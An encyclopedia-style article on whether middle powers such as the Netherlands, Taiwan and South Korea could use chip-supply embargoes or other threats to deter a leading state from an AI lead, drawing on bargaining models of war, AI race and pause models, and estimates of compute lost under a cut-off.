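# Middle-power deterrence and the containment of a potential AI hegemon

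## Which states are meant, what they fear, and what a threat must do

Middle-power deterrence, in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), is the idea that states weaker than the United States and China could use threats to keep a leading AI power from gaining an irreversible lead. The threats under discussion range from withholding the machines that make advanced chips to using nuclear weapons, with trade penalties and the sabotage of data centres in between. Strategists took the idea from the Cold War, when two superpowers could each destroy the other. Middle powers cannot match the state they want to restrain in this way, and the main dispute is whether they can make up for that.

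In March 2025, a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) described deterrence between superpowers, in which each state threatens to disable any rival's AI project that aims at dominance. Late that year, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper on the strategies states would choose without coordination, extended the question to weaker states. It concluded that they can neither compete seriously nor, acting alone, press a superpower to halt. The issue became a practical one in June 2026, when Washington cut off foreign access to the strongest models of the American developer Anthropic. Washington later lifted the restriction, but *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argued that the episode showed how far the rest of the world depends on the whims of one government.

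### Middle powers and their fears

A middle power is a state with real economic, technical or military weight that cannot match the United States or China overall, such as South Korea, with its chip industry and large army. Lists of middle powers vary somewhat. In 2018 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* described them as prosperous, technologically advanced countries with small or medium-sized populations, and named Australia, France, Singapore and South Korea. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, counts the European Union (EU), the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. India is too poor and too populous to meet the 2018 description. The members of Segal's list are all well behind the two leaders, and by that standard Russia also qualifies, although neither list includes it. So does Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise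 as a state but which is essential to any account of AI chips.

An AI hegemon is a state whose lead in AI lets it dominate all others. The United States would be one, for example, if it alone had AI good enough to break into any government's networks. No such state exists now. Most of the literature casts the United States in the role, but China could also fill it. Whether either government wants the role is less clear than the word "race" suggests. Anton Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, observes that neither superpower has a well-articulated idea of what winning would be, and that both are split over whether their rivalry must end in a military contest. This makes them difficult to deter, since it is hard to threaten a government out of a plan it has not settled on.

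A decisive strategic advantage would make its holder a hegemon. This is a lead large enough for the holder to get its way against all others and keep doing so. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb fell short because it lasted only four years and did not keep the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe. A system that could disarm every rival at once and keep them disarmed would give its holder such an advantage.

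IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains how AI might make one state dominant. In its scenario, one developer automates AI research, so that its AI systems improve the next ones and a small lead widens quickly. The leader then has time to interfere with its adversaries' AI projects while it builds up an economic, then an industrial and finally a military advantage, perhaps with weapons that nobody else has thought of. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes the stronger claim that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks of research, the leader's advantage can only grow. This assumes that followers cannot catch up by copying or stealing, and that nothing outside the laboratory slows the leader down. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, predicts that the gap between middle powers and great powers will, if anything, grow,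 but argues that the leaders will still depend on other countries and outside resources, and will have trouble putting AI to use at home. That dependence matters for deterrence because a state can still threaten a leader that needs it.

Middle powers have other fears besides domination. In the late-2025 paper, an unrestrained race ends in one of three ways: one state wins; humans lose control of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), which kills or permanently disempowers them; or a state that is falling behind attacks, and the superpowers go to war. Middle powers would suffer in all three cases and have little influence over which one happens. Even a loyal ally of the winner would have no recourse if the winner later violated its sovereignty. A lesser fear, which doesn't depend on superintelligence, is that a government and its companies will lose access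 to the best AI models overnight because of a decision made in another country.

### Near-peers in one thing at a time

Military writers call a state a near-peer when its forces come close to those of the strongest power. No middle power is a near-peer in the two things that matter most in AI, frontier models (the most capable models of the day) and compute (the computing power, mostly AI chips in data centres, used to train and run AI). According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent or so, and US companies own part of that. Five US companies owned an estimated 71 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever it was located.

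Germany, Japan and France used to lead in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* found that by May 2025 they were marginal in the clusters that matter for AI. Segal reports that the United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen, and all of Europe three. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* suggests the imbalance will persist, with Europe holding around 5 percent of global compute in 2031, China 15 percent, and everyone else outside the United States 11 percent.

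China is a distant second in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. If China ever became the leader, it would have to do so in a different way from the United States, and threats that work against the United States might not work against China.

Some middle powers, however, match or surpass both leaders in a single asset. Advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print very fine circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Making EUV machines and making leading AI chips are both chokepoints,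 which are steps in a supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and that nobody can soon replace.

The table lists the main holdings. A dash means the state has little of the asset, or too little for its loss to matter to a superpower.

| State | Chip-making tools | Chip fabrication | Memory | Nuclear forces | Cyber forces | Market size | Capital | Hosted data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
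| Netherlands | Only maker of EUV machines | – | – | – | – | Through the EU | Large pension funds | – |
| Germany | Optics and lasers for EUV machines | – | – | – | – | Through the EU | Large | – |
| Taiwan | – | Almost every leading AI chip | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| South Korea | – | Advanced, behind Taiwan | Among the top makers | – | – | Medium | Medium | – |
| Japan | Several key tools and materials | – | Some | – | – | Large | Large | Large sites planned |
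| United Kingdom | – | – | – | Submarine-based | Strong | Medium | Global financial centre | – |
| France | – | – | – | Submarines and aircraft | Strong | Through the EU | Medium | – |
| India | – | – | – | Land, air and sea | Some | 1.4 billion people, low incomes | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates | – | – | – | – | – | – | Large state funds | Large US-linked campus |
| Russia | – | – | – | Comparable to the United States | Strong | – | – | – |
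| EU as a bloc | Through its members | – | – | Through France | Through its members | Comparable to the two leaders | Large | Some |

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have the most control over the supply of chips, but they have no nuclear weapons and rely on the United States for protection. Britain, France, India and Russia could answer an attack with nuclear weapons, but none of them could cut off a supply that an American AI company cannot do without. At least two governments would therefore have to agree on any threat that combined a supply cutoff with nuclear protection.

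An entry in the table also does not mean that a government can use that part of the supply chain as leverage. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and separates those that a country's firms supply from those that take place on its territory. Swiss-based firms supply nine, but Switzerland hosts only one; Vietnam hosts four, and its own firms supply one. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link amounts to government control. The Dutch government can refuse ASML an export licence, but it does not own the company. The Emirates can, in principle, switch off a data centre on their territory, but they cannot make an American firm hand over the model that runs in it.

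### What a threat must do

Deterrence uses a threat to stop someone from starting an action. For example, the Netherlands might warn that it will halt exports of lithography machines if the United States hands its AI research over to AI systems. Compellence uses a threat to make someone stop or undo an action already under way. If the handover had already happened, the Dutch might threaten to halt exports unless Washington reversed it. Compellence is usually harder because the target has to back down in public, while a deterred state can always say that it never meant to act. American and Chinese companies are already building frontier AI, so a demand that they give it up is compellence. To return to deterrence, middle powers must draw a red line (an announced threshold whose crossing triggers a stated response) at a step that nobody has yet taken.

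A threat can work by denial or by punishment. Denial makes the action fail, as when a training run cannot take place because the chips do not arrive. Punishment makes the target lose more than it gains from the action, as when the run goes ahead but the EU shuts its market to the companies behind it. The encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory* gives the rough rule that, for a threat to succeed, the harm a state can impose for defiance plus the benefits it can offer for compliance should exceed what the target gains by defying plus what it loses by complying. A government that believes permanent dominance is within reach has a great deal to gain by defying, so punishment looks weak unless it is enormous.

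A threat must also be credible, meaning that the target believes the threatener will carry it out if the target does not comply. A French threat to answer a nuclear attack on Paris is credible, but a French threat to use nuclear weapons over a training run in Texas would have very little credibility. The economist Thomas Schelling explains why in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Nations bluff, and they also make threats sincerely and then change their minds when the moment comes. People believe without proof that a country will defend its own soil. Nobody supposed that Churchill had worked through the costs and benefits before he promised to fight on the beaches. But a country has to convince others that it will carry out threats over anything further from home, such as a foreign data centre.

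*Credible commitments*, an introduction to the theory of threats and promises, lists several ways to make a threat credible. A state can reduce its own freedom of action, for instance by passing a law that stops exports automatically once inspectors confirm that the leader has crossed a red line. It can change its own future payoffs, for instance by signing a treaty that penalises it for giving way. Or it can manipulate risk by starting a confrontation that neither side fully controls. The same text argues that, contrary to a common belief, a threat can work even if it would not hurt the target more than the state that carries it out. This helps middle powers, since an embargo might cost the Dutch more, in proportion, than the Americans. The threat's credibility depends on whether the Dutch government, when the time came, would rather impose the embargo than let the matter pass.

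The last requirement is assurance, a believable promise that whoever complies will not be harmed anyway. An example is a guarantee that chip deliveries will resume as soon as the leader halts its project. Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the pain must appear contingent on the victim's behaviour, because a victim who expects to suffer regardless has no reason to give in. Assurance is unusually difficult in AI because Washington's greatest fear about a halt is that China will use it to catch up, and the Netherlands can make promises only about Dutch exports, not about Chinese restraint.

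### Stopping the lead, slowing it, or sharing in it

Governments that want "leverage" over the leader may want quite different things from it, and the differences affect what they should threaten.

Stopping the lead means that no state ever gains a decisive strategic advantage. It is the most demanding aim, since the leader's restraint and the threat behind it must both last for as long as the technology could provide that advantage. Who must stop depends on what the threatening states fear. If they fear domination, two or three rivals of similar strength may be enough to protect them. If they fear loss of control, a second developer is no safer than the first, so a demand on Washington achieves little without the same demand on Beijing. No middle power could enforce either version alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that together such states can preserve meaningful technological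 agency, which is a much weaker claim than that they can stop a superpower.

Slowing the leader gains months or years. It can work without the leader's consent, because withholding a machine delays a factory even if Washington ignores the demand behind it. China already faces similar restrictions. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 without access to foreign memory chips. But the United States backs those restrictions, and middle powers trying to slow the United States would not have that support. Unless someone uses the added time for safety research, an agreement or catching up, the delay only postpones the danger. If it slows only one of the two leaders, it may also put the other ahead.

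Keeping a share in the benefits is the most modest aim, and the closest to what governments are doing now. States with this aim can accept any lead, provided they keep access to what the leader builds. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that if progress is fast and models are closely guarded, the best option for some middle powers may be a place in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. The Emirates have made some progress toward this aim with money and energy instead. According to Chatham House, they became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme, and obtained access to advanced models in return for their investment.

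The research group Forethought discusses an explicit bargain in which middle powers supply chips to the United States in return for access to frontier AI, and could sell to China instead if Washington refused. But Forethought also notes that once the United States has superintelligence, it may no longer need its allies' chips and could then drop its side of the deal. Since the chips also go into the leader's data centres, a government that takes this bargain is helping to build the lead that it might later want to stop.

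## Why a state falling behind might threaten, and when the leader would yield

Washington would be free to drop a chips-for-access bargain later. Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem. A state that is gaining power cannot guarantee that it will keep a deal once it is stronger, so a state that is losing power may prefer a confrontation now to any deal its rival can offer.

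### Promises that a shift in power undoes

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* starts by explaining why states normally do better to bargain than to fight. Suppose Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating its neighbour Weakville. War would do both of them great harm, so both do better by splitting whatever they are quarrelling over roughly 80 to 20. The essay argues that such bargains may fail as one state nears superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem.

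In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how this can happen even between states that understand each other perfectly. Suppose Weakville's chance of winning a war against Strongland will soon fall from 20 to 5 percent. Strongland can promise to keep leaving Weakville a fifth of the stake, but after the shift it can demand more, and Weakville will then do better to give in than to fight. Both states can foresee this, so Weakville cannot rely on the promise. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no invasion. He reads the war over Kuwait this way. As an oil hegemon, Iraq would have had a strong hold over the United States, which relied on oil, even though Iraq was never going to invade it.

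Fearon also applies the argument to 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but clearly no one could have enforced the promise, so it was not worth making. Fearon doesn't claim that this caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of decline probably made them more willing to risk war.

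The weaker state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no reason to fight now. A middle power could therefore wait if its threat would still work after the leader had pulled ahead. A threat based on control over chip-making tools may not last that long, because a leader with superintelligence might find a substitute for them. The argument also assumes that the weaker state can foresee the shift in power.

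### How much a weak state will pay to confront

A small calculation gives the conditions for confrontation. Suppose the stake, a say over how the world uses AI, is worth 1 each year. The weaker state has a chance p of prevailing in a confrontation today, and from next year its chance is p − D. Whoever prevails keeps the whole stake forever. Confrontation does the weaker state a one-time harm of c. A benefit of 1 next year is worth d today, where d is the discount factor, so keeping the stake forever is worth 1/(1 − d).

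A state that confronts now can expect p/(1 − d) − c. If it waits, the most the leader can do is to hand over the whole stake for the current year, which is worth 1. From next year the leader takes all it can and leaves the weaker state only what a later confrontation would bring, (p − D)/(1 − d) − c. That sum counts for d times as much today. No offer can prevent confrontation when

p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × [(p − D)/(1 − d) − c]

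which simplifies to

p + dD/(1 − d) > 1 + c(1 − d).

This is Fearon's condition, written in terms of the weaker state's chances instead of the stronger state's. Confrontation becomes more attractive with a larger loss of power and less attractive with a larger cost.

With Weakville's figures, p = 0.2 and D = 0.15, and with d = 0.9, the whole stake is worth 10. If confrontation costs 0.4, confronting is worth 1.6 and waiting is worth 1.09, so Weakville confronts. The simplified formula holds only while a later confrontation would still be worth something to Weakville, which here means a cost of up to 0.5. Above that, the leader can later leave Weakville nothing, so waiting is worth exactly 1 and the break-even cost is 1, not the 5.5 the formula would give. The table compares Weakville with a stronger rival whose chance would fall from 50 percent to the same 5 percent.

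| Cost of confrontation | Value of waiting, either state | Value of confronting, 20 percent chance | Value of confronting, 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.09 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | −8 | −5 |

The stronger rival is willing to bear four times the cost that Weakville is. This is a problem for middle-power deterrence because a state with little chance of prevailing and much to lose gives in, even when it knows that its position will get worse. South Korea depends on the United States for its defence, so its cost of confrontation, c, is high even before it withholds any memory chips. China, with better odds and less dependence, might confront the leader in the same situation.

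The calculation makes waiting look better than it would be, because no leader would give a middle power the whole stake for a year. If the leader offered Weakville only 0.3, the break-even cost would rise to 1.7. The assumption that the loser gets nothing also fits a war better than an embargo. A government whose embargo failed would probably keep something, which makes an embargo less risky to start. But a successful embargo might delay the leader by only a few years rather than stop it permanently.

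Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general test. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to divide after each side gets what it could secure by fighting. This test is stricter than Fearon's, and it applies no matter who makes the offers, whereas Fearon has the stronger state make every demand. In the example, confrontation is certain only if Weakville's cost plus 0.9 times the leader's cost is less than 0.55. A confrontation that would hurt the leader therefore leaves more room for a deal, because the leader can credibly share what it saves by avoiding one.

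Powell also considers conflicts that permanently destroy a fixed fraction of the stake, rather than causing a one-time loss. If both states are very patient, the declining state fights only when D × (1 − f) is greater than f, where f is the fraction destroyed. With D at 0.15, it fights only if the conflict would destroy less than about 13 percent of the stake. A year's trade embargo might stay below that threshold, but a war that wrecked Taiwan's chip factories would be much less likely to.

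### What the leader weighs

A threat that a weak state is willing to make may still fail. The leader yields only if q × L > G, where q is the leader's estimate of the chance that the weak state will carry out the threat, L is the loss the leader would then suffer, and G is what the leader expects to gain by continuing rather than stopping. If Washington thinks an embargo is 50 percent likely and puts the damage at 20, it will give up a project only if it expects to gain less than 10 by continuing.

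The threatener's first difficulty is getting the victim to believe the threat. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) points out that carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener or is irrational, so the victim has reason to doubt it. Words alone do little to remove this doubt, because a state that would never act gains just as much from sounding determined. Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War shows how such doubt can lead to a war that harms both sides. In 1903 Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria. Russia refused them, largely because it believed that so weak a state would not dare to attack. Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance of winning, partly because it had much better intelligence, but Japan couldn't explain this to the Russians without spoiling its plans. It attacked in 1904. A middle power with hidden access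 to an American data centre would face the same difficulty, since revealing the access would let the operator close it.

The second difficulty is that G is enormous if the leader stands to gain permanent dominance, so the leader is least likely to yield when other states have the most reason to threaten it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that even threats of military attack would deter AI progress, in part because a state may be able to race to superintelligence first.

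The risk of losing control of the AI, by contrast, makes the leader more likely to yield. Suppose the leader values a safe win at 100 and stopping at 0. An embargo that reduces the value of continuing by 20 will not stop it, even if the embargo is certain. But if there is also a 15 percent chance of losing control, which the leader values at −500, the expected value of continuing without an embargo falls to 10. The leader then yields if it thinks the embargo is more than 50 percent likely. The figures are invented, but they show that a modest threat can persuade a government to stop if it already fears its own project. They also assume that stopping is safe, which may not be true if another state carries on.

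### Racing, pausing and the states left out

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions of those who want the United States to race to build superintelligence: that it would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Progress fast enough to give a decisive advantage would also make the AI hardest to control. Even if it could be controlled, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions.

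Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They give each side a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing. A state that races alone should get 2, and one that holds back alone should get 0, but their table swaps these two figures, which would remove the dilemma by making restraint the best choice whatever the other side did. On the corrected figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. This threshold is low because the payoff for mutual restraint is set at 10, a figure that a government expecting to win the race safely would not accept.

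Their paper also gives an example that favours racing. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards a Chinese lead as no better than a loss of control. A government that cares only about survival would therefore build superintelligence, and the loss of trade would not deter it. To change that decision, a middle power would have to put the leader's survival at risk or reduce the 20 percent chance by restraining China.

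In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a loss of control must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. Their model has two states, and each either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both states suffer damage C. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control. The result also depends on how far apart the two states are in the race and how uncertain it is that the technology can be built.

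The model has four possible "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust either outcome is stable, so each state does what it expects the other to do. In Subversion the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. Under the formulas in the paper's appendix, two equally capable states with W at 1 and low uncertainty both race if C is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Subversion arises when one state is ahead. For example, if the leader would win 88 percent of the time with both states acting alike, and C is 2, the leader pauses and the follower races. Pressure to pause would then need to target the follower.

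Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived harm of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes since 2023. These are better evidence of what researchers and voters think than of what a government would give up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that its goals match what people intend.

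When both states pause in the model, one of them still wins, though more safely, and at W = 1 the loser still gets nothing. A pause would therefore help a middle power that fears extinction, but not one that fears domination.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* discusses, without a formal model, three dangers of such a race: that a rival wins, that the race leads to war, and that humans lose control. It gives three reasons to doubt that the commitment problem would lead to an attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and they think a preventive attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly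 improving itself.

None of the three works models a third state's choices. Katzke and Futerman mention Russia as a possible attacker, but their game has two players, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is about the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues justify using two players by pointing to the concentration of computing power and talent. They leave larger games to future work and expect that more players would make a pause harder, but the players they have in mind are additional developers, not suppliers or customers who could punish a developer.

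Such punishment is easy to add to their model as a deduction from the payoff of racing. Suppose again that the two states are equal and W is 1. If losing control did no harm, the deduction would have to be about 0.2, a fifth of the value of a safe win, to make a state pause when its rival also pauses. If losing control were as bad as a safe win is good, 0.07 would be enough. Against a rival that kept racing, the figure would still be about 0.22. Middle powers would therefore get much more from a threat that restrained both superpowers than from one aimed at Washington alone. Even a deduction of 0.07 would be hard to impose through an embargo, since a safe win here means supremacy over the other superpower.

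### Whether a lead would be decisive

All of this depends on how much of an advantage a lead in AI gives. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case that a lead would be decisive, which it calls the dominance doctrine. The argument starts, as IAPS's scenario does, with automated AI research widening a small lead. Shortages of chips or energy might slow this, but better AI could help overcome them. The leader then turns its advantage into military power, for example through cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation or factories that build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues cite, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also raises the possibility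 that superintelligence would produce a "wonder weapon" able to overwhelm any enemy system.

The first part of this argument is stronger. Rendall and colleagues think that AI coding agents may already be an early stage of the feedback between AI and AI research. But a growing lead in AI is not yet a lead in submarines or missile defences. Katzke and Futerman name two conditions for it to become one. First, military capability would have to jump, because other states could keep up or interfere if it rose gradually. Second, the new capability would have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

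Fearon himself is among the sceptics. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he considers how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear state, such as by finding its submarines or building an impenetrable missile shield. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Other sceptics expect espionage to erase any lead. Even a superintelligence's ideas must also go through procurement and production before they can change a war. Amadori and colleagues describe a broader school, the replacement doctrine, which expects AI to take over much human work without ever giving one state the means to prevail over all the others.

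The two sides differ most over how far present knowledge can settle the question. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. They are right, but this does not make any particular superweapon more probable. The need to build, test and deploy weapons at scale is a good reason to expect that a lead of a few months would not be enough to disarm a large nuclear power. It is a weaker reason if the lead lasts for years and AI also speeds up manufacturing.

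A less decisive lead would make the leader easier to restrain. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the loser keeps 30 percent of the winner's payoff, the boundaries of the Trust world fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. A promise not to exploit the lead could have a similar effect if others believed it, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds that the United States would struggle to convince states that already expect it to trample them.

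Governments will act on what they believe about the lead, and their beliefs may be wrong. IAPS therefore includes a separate premise that Beijing expects either the Communist Party to fall or China to cease to be a great power. It would take less to endanger a middle power without nuclear weapons. Fearon's dispute with the dominance doctrine is largely about whether AI could disarm a nuclear state, and the leading state would not need to do that to dictate terms to the Netherlands or South Korea.

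## Cutting off chips and the machines that make them

The Netherlands and South Korea could not resist such terms by force, but the leader's AI industry depends on companies in both countries. The supply chain for AI chips also runs through Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United States, as Phenicie explains in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*. Phenicie examines how hard it would be for China to rebuild that chain at home. The United States would find it easier because American companies already supply much of the chain, but a middle power could refuse to sell them the rest.

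### The chain from lithography to packaging

A chip factory prints circuit patterns, layer by layer, on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into chips. A packaging plant then joins the processors to their memory. The table lists the main foreign suppliers at each step. The market shares are approximate figures for 2025, except for ASML's. The replacement times are rough estimates of how long the United States would need if money were no obstacle.

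| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Share of the world market | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100 percent | Ten years or more |
| Mirrors and lasers for EUV machines | Zeiss and Trumpf (Germany) | Nearly everything ASML uses | Close to ten years |
| Photoresist | Several Japanese companies | About 90 percent | One to three years |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 70 percent of contract chipmaking | Four years or more |
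| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | About 80 percent | Two to four years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most AI chips | One to three years |

An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of tin to produce light, which mirrors guide onto the wafer. ASML buys the machine's parts from about 800 suppliers, according to IAI's *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026). Two German companies make critical parts: Zeiss makes the mirrors, to tolerances of tens of picometres (trillionths of a metre), and Trumpf makes the laser amplifiers. Germany could therefore stop EUV machine production almost as surely as the Netherlands could. A rival to ASML would have to match all three companies. ASML worked on EUV for about two decades before chipmakers used it in volume production.

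Chipmakers print circuit patterns in photoresist, a light-sensitive coating. Factories need little of it, but they tune their whole process to one recipe, so changing suppliers can take a year or more of testing. Photoresist also spoils, usually within a year, which limits stockpiling. American companies make some photoresist, so the United States would have some production to build on.

Other materials are equally cheap and necessary. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) finds that the $1 trillion chip industry depends on a specialty gas and chemical industry of about $5 billion. A country that withholds such a material can do great damage while losing very little revenue. But the leader can protect itself cheaply. AEI recommends buying from more varied sources and having chipmakers approve second suppliers in advance. AEI is concerned about China, but the same precautions would work against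 a cutoff by Japan.

China's hold over materials is stronger. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Its cuts in mineral exports forced Washington to retreat on technology controls in 2025, according to Teer (2025) in *Tech War 2.0*. Among middle powers, Japan probably comes closest to this kind of hold with its position in photoresist.

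Fabrication is much harder to replace, even though Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips. TSMC took more than four years from announcing its first Arizona factory to producing chips there in volume. A company without TSMC's experience would probably need longer. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026) points out that a small pool of experienced engineers holds much of the necessary knowledge.

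An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough. SK Hynix had more than half of the HBM market in 2025, and Samsung and the American company Micron had roughly a fifth each. Micron's supply weakens any South Korean threat to cut off HBM, although Micron makes much of its memory in Japan and Taiwan.

Packaging is probably the easiest step to move. American and other Asian companies already do some of it, and the machines are less specialized. Building capacity still takes time. When TSMC began making chips in Arizona, it had to send them back to Taiwan for packaging.

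### Finished chips, new machines and servicing

Governments along this chain could withhold finished chips, new chip-making machines, or the servicing and spare parts that keep existing machines running. Some of these measures would take effect much faster than others.

Cutting off finished chips would work fastest. If Taiwan stopped shipments, American companies would run out of new chips to install once they had used those in transit and in warehouses, probably within weeks or a few months. They have little spare computing capacity. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. But the chips already in data centres would keep working for years, so an embargo can't stop a training run that has already begun, or any later one that fits on the hardware the leader already owns.

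Cutting off new machines would take effect slowly. Factories would keep using the machines they had, and those that had just received one would still be installing and adjusting it. Leading-edge chips then take several months to make. The leader might not notice a shortage of computing power for a year. If it expected to reach superintelligence within that year, the threat would do almost nothing to deter it.

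ASML could also stop servicing the EUV machines a factory already has. These machines wear out parts and need frequent attention from specialists, many of them ASML's own staff. Without them, the factory's output would start to fall within weeks or months, depending on how many spare parts it held and how much its own engineers could repair. ASML would know which machines to stop servicing, since it told American officials that it can account for every installed EUV machine through remote telemetry (data that the machines send back), according to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026).

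ASML could also withhold upgrades, which let a factory get more out of the machines it already has. The upgrade business was surprisingly strong in the third quarter of 2026, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). Chipmakers have good reason to want upgrades because new machines are scarce. Shilov writes in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) that demand will probably exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and that customers are already eager to secure orders for 2030.

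### How much computing power the leader would lose

A simple calculation shows how the speed of a cut-off matters. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, or grows 2.52-fold a year. Suppose the leader's stock of computing power is S today and would grow at the same rate without an embargo. It would reach 2.52S after one year and 6.35S after two.

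If the supply of new chips stops completely, the leader still has S after a year, which is 40 percent of what it expected to have by then. After two years, it has 16 percent of what it expected.

If the cutoff covers only new chipmaking machines, factories keep producing chips at today's rate. A stock S that grows smoothly 2.52-fold a year initially adds about 0.92S a year (0.92 is the natural logarithm of 2.52). At that constant rate, the leader has 1.92S after one year and 2.85S after two, or 76 and 45 percent of what it expected.

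| Time after the cut-off | Expected stock | All new chips stop | Only new machines stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.52S | S (40 percent) | 1.92S (76 percent) |
| Two years | 6.35S | S (16 percent) | 2.85S (45 percent) |
| Three years | 16S | S (6 percent) | 3.77S (24 percent) |

Under a machine embargo, the leader would reach the stock expected after one year about eight months late, and the stock expected after two years nearly four years late. Cutting off servicing for the machines would do more harm. If this reduced chip output steadily to zero over the first year, the leader would have 58 percent of its expected stock after one year and 23 percent after two.

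The example assumes steady growth, no stockpiles, no retirement of old chips and no gains in efficiency. The actual growth rate could be lower or higher. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, though it is not statistically significant. But Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a complete halt in chip supplies would leave the leader with 30 percent of its expected stock after one year and 9 percent after two. An embargo takes away growth, so a faster-growing industry loses more.

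Stockpiles would delay these losses. If factories already had enough machines on the way to keep growing normally for a year, the leader would lose nothing from a machine embargo in that year and would still have 76 percent of its expected stock after two. Retirements would increase the losses, because the leader could not replace chips that failed.

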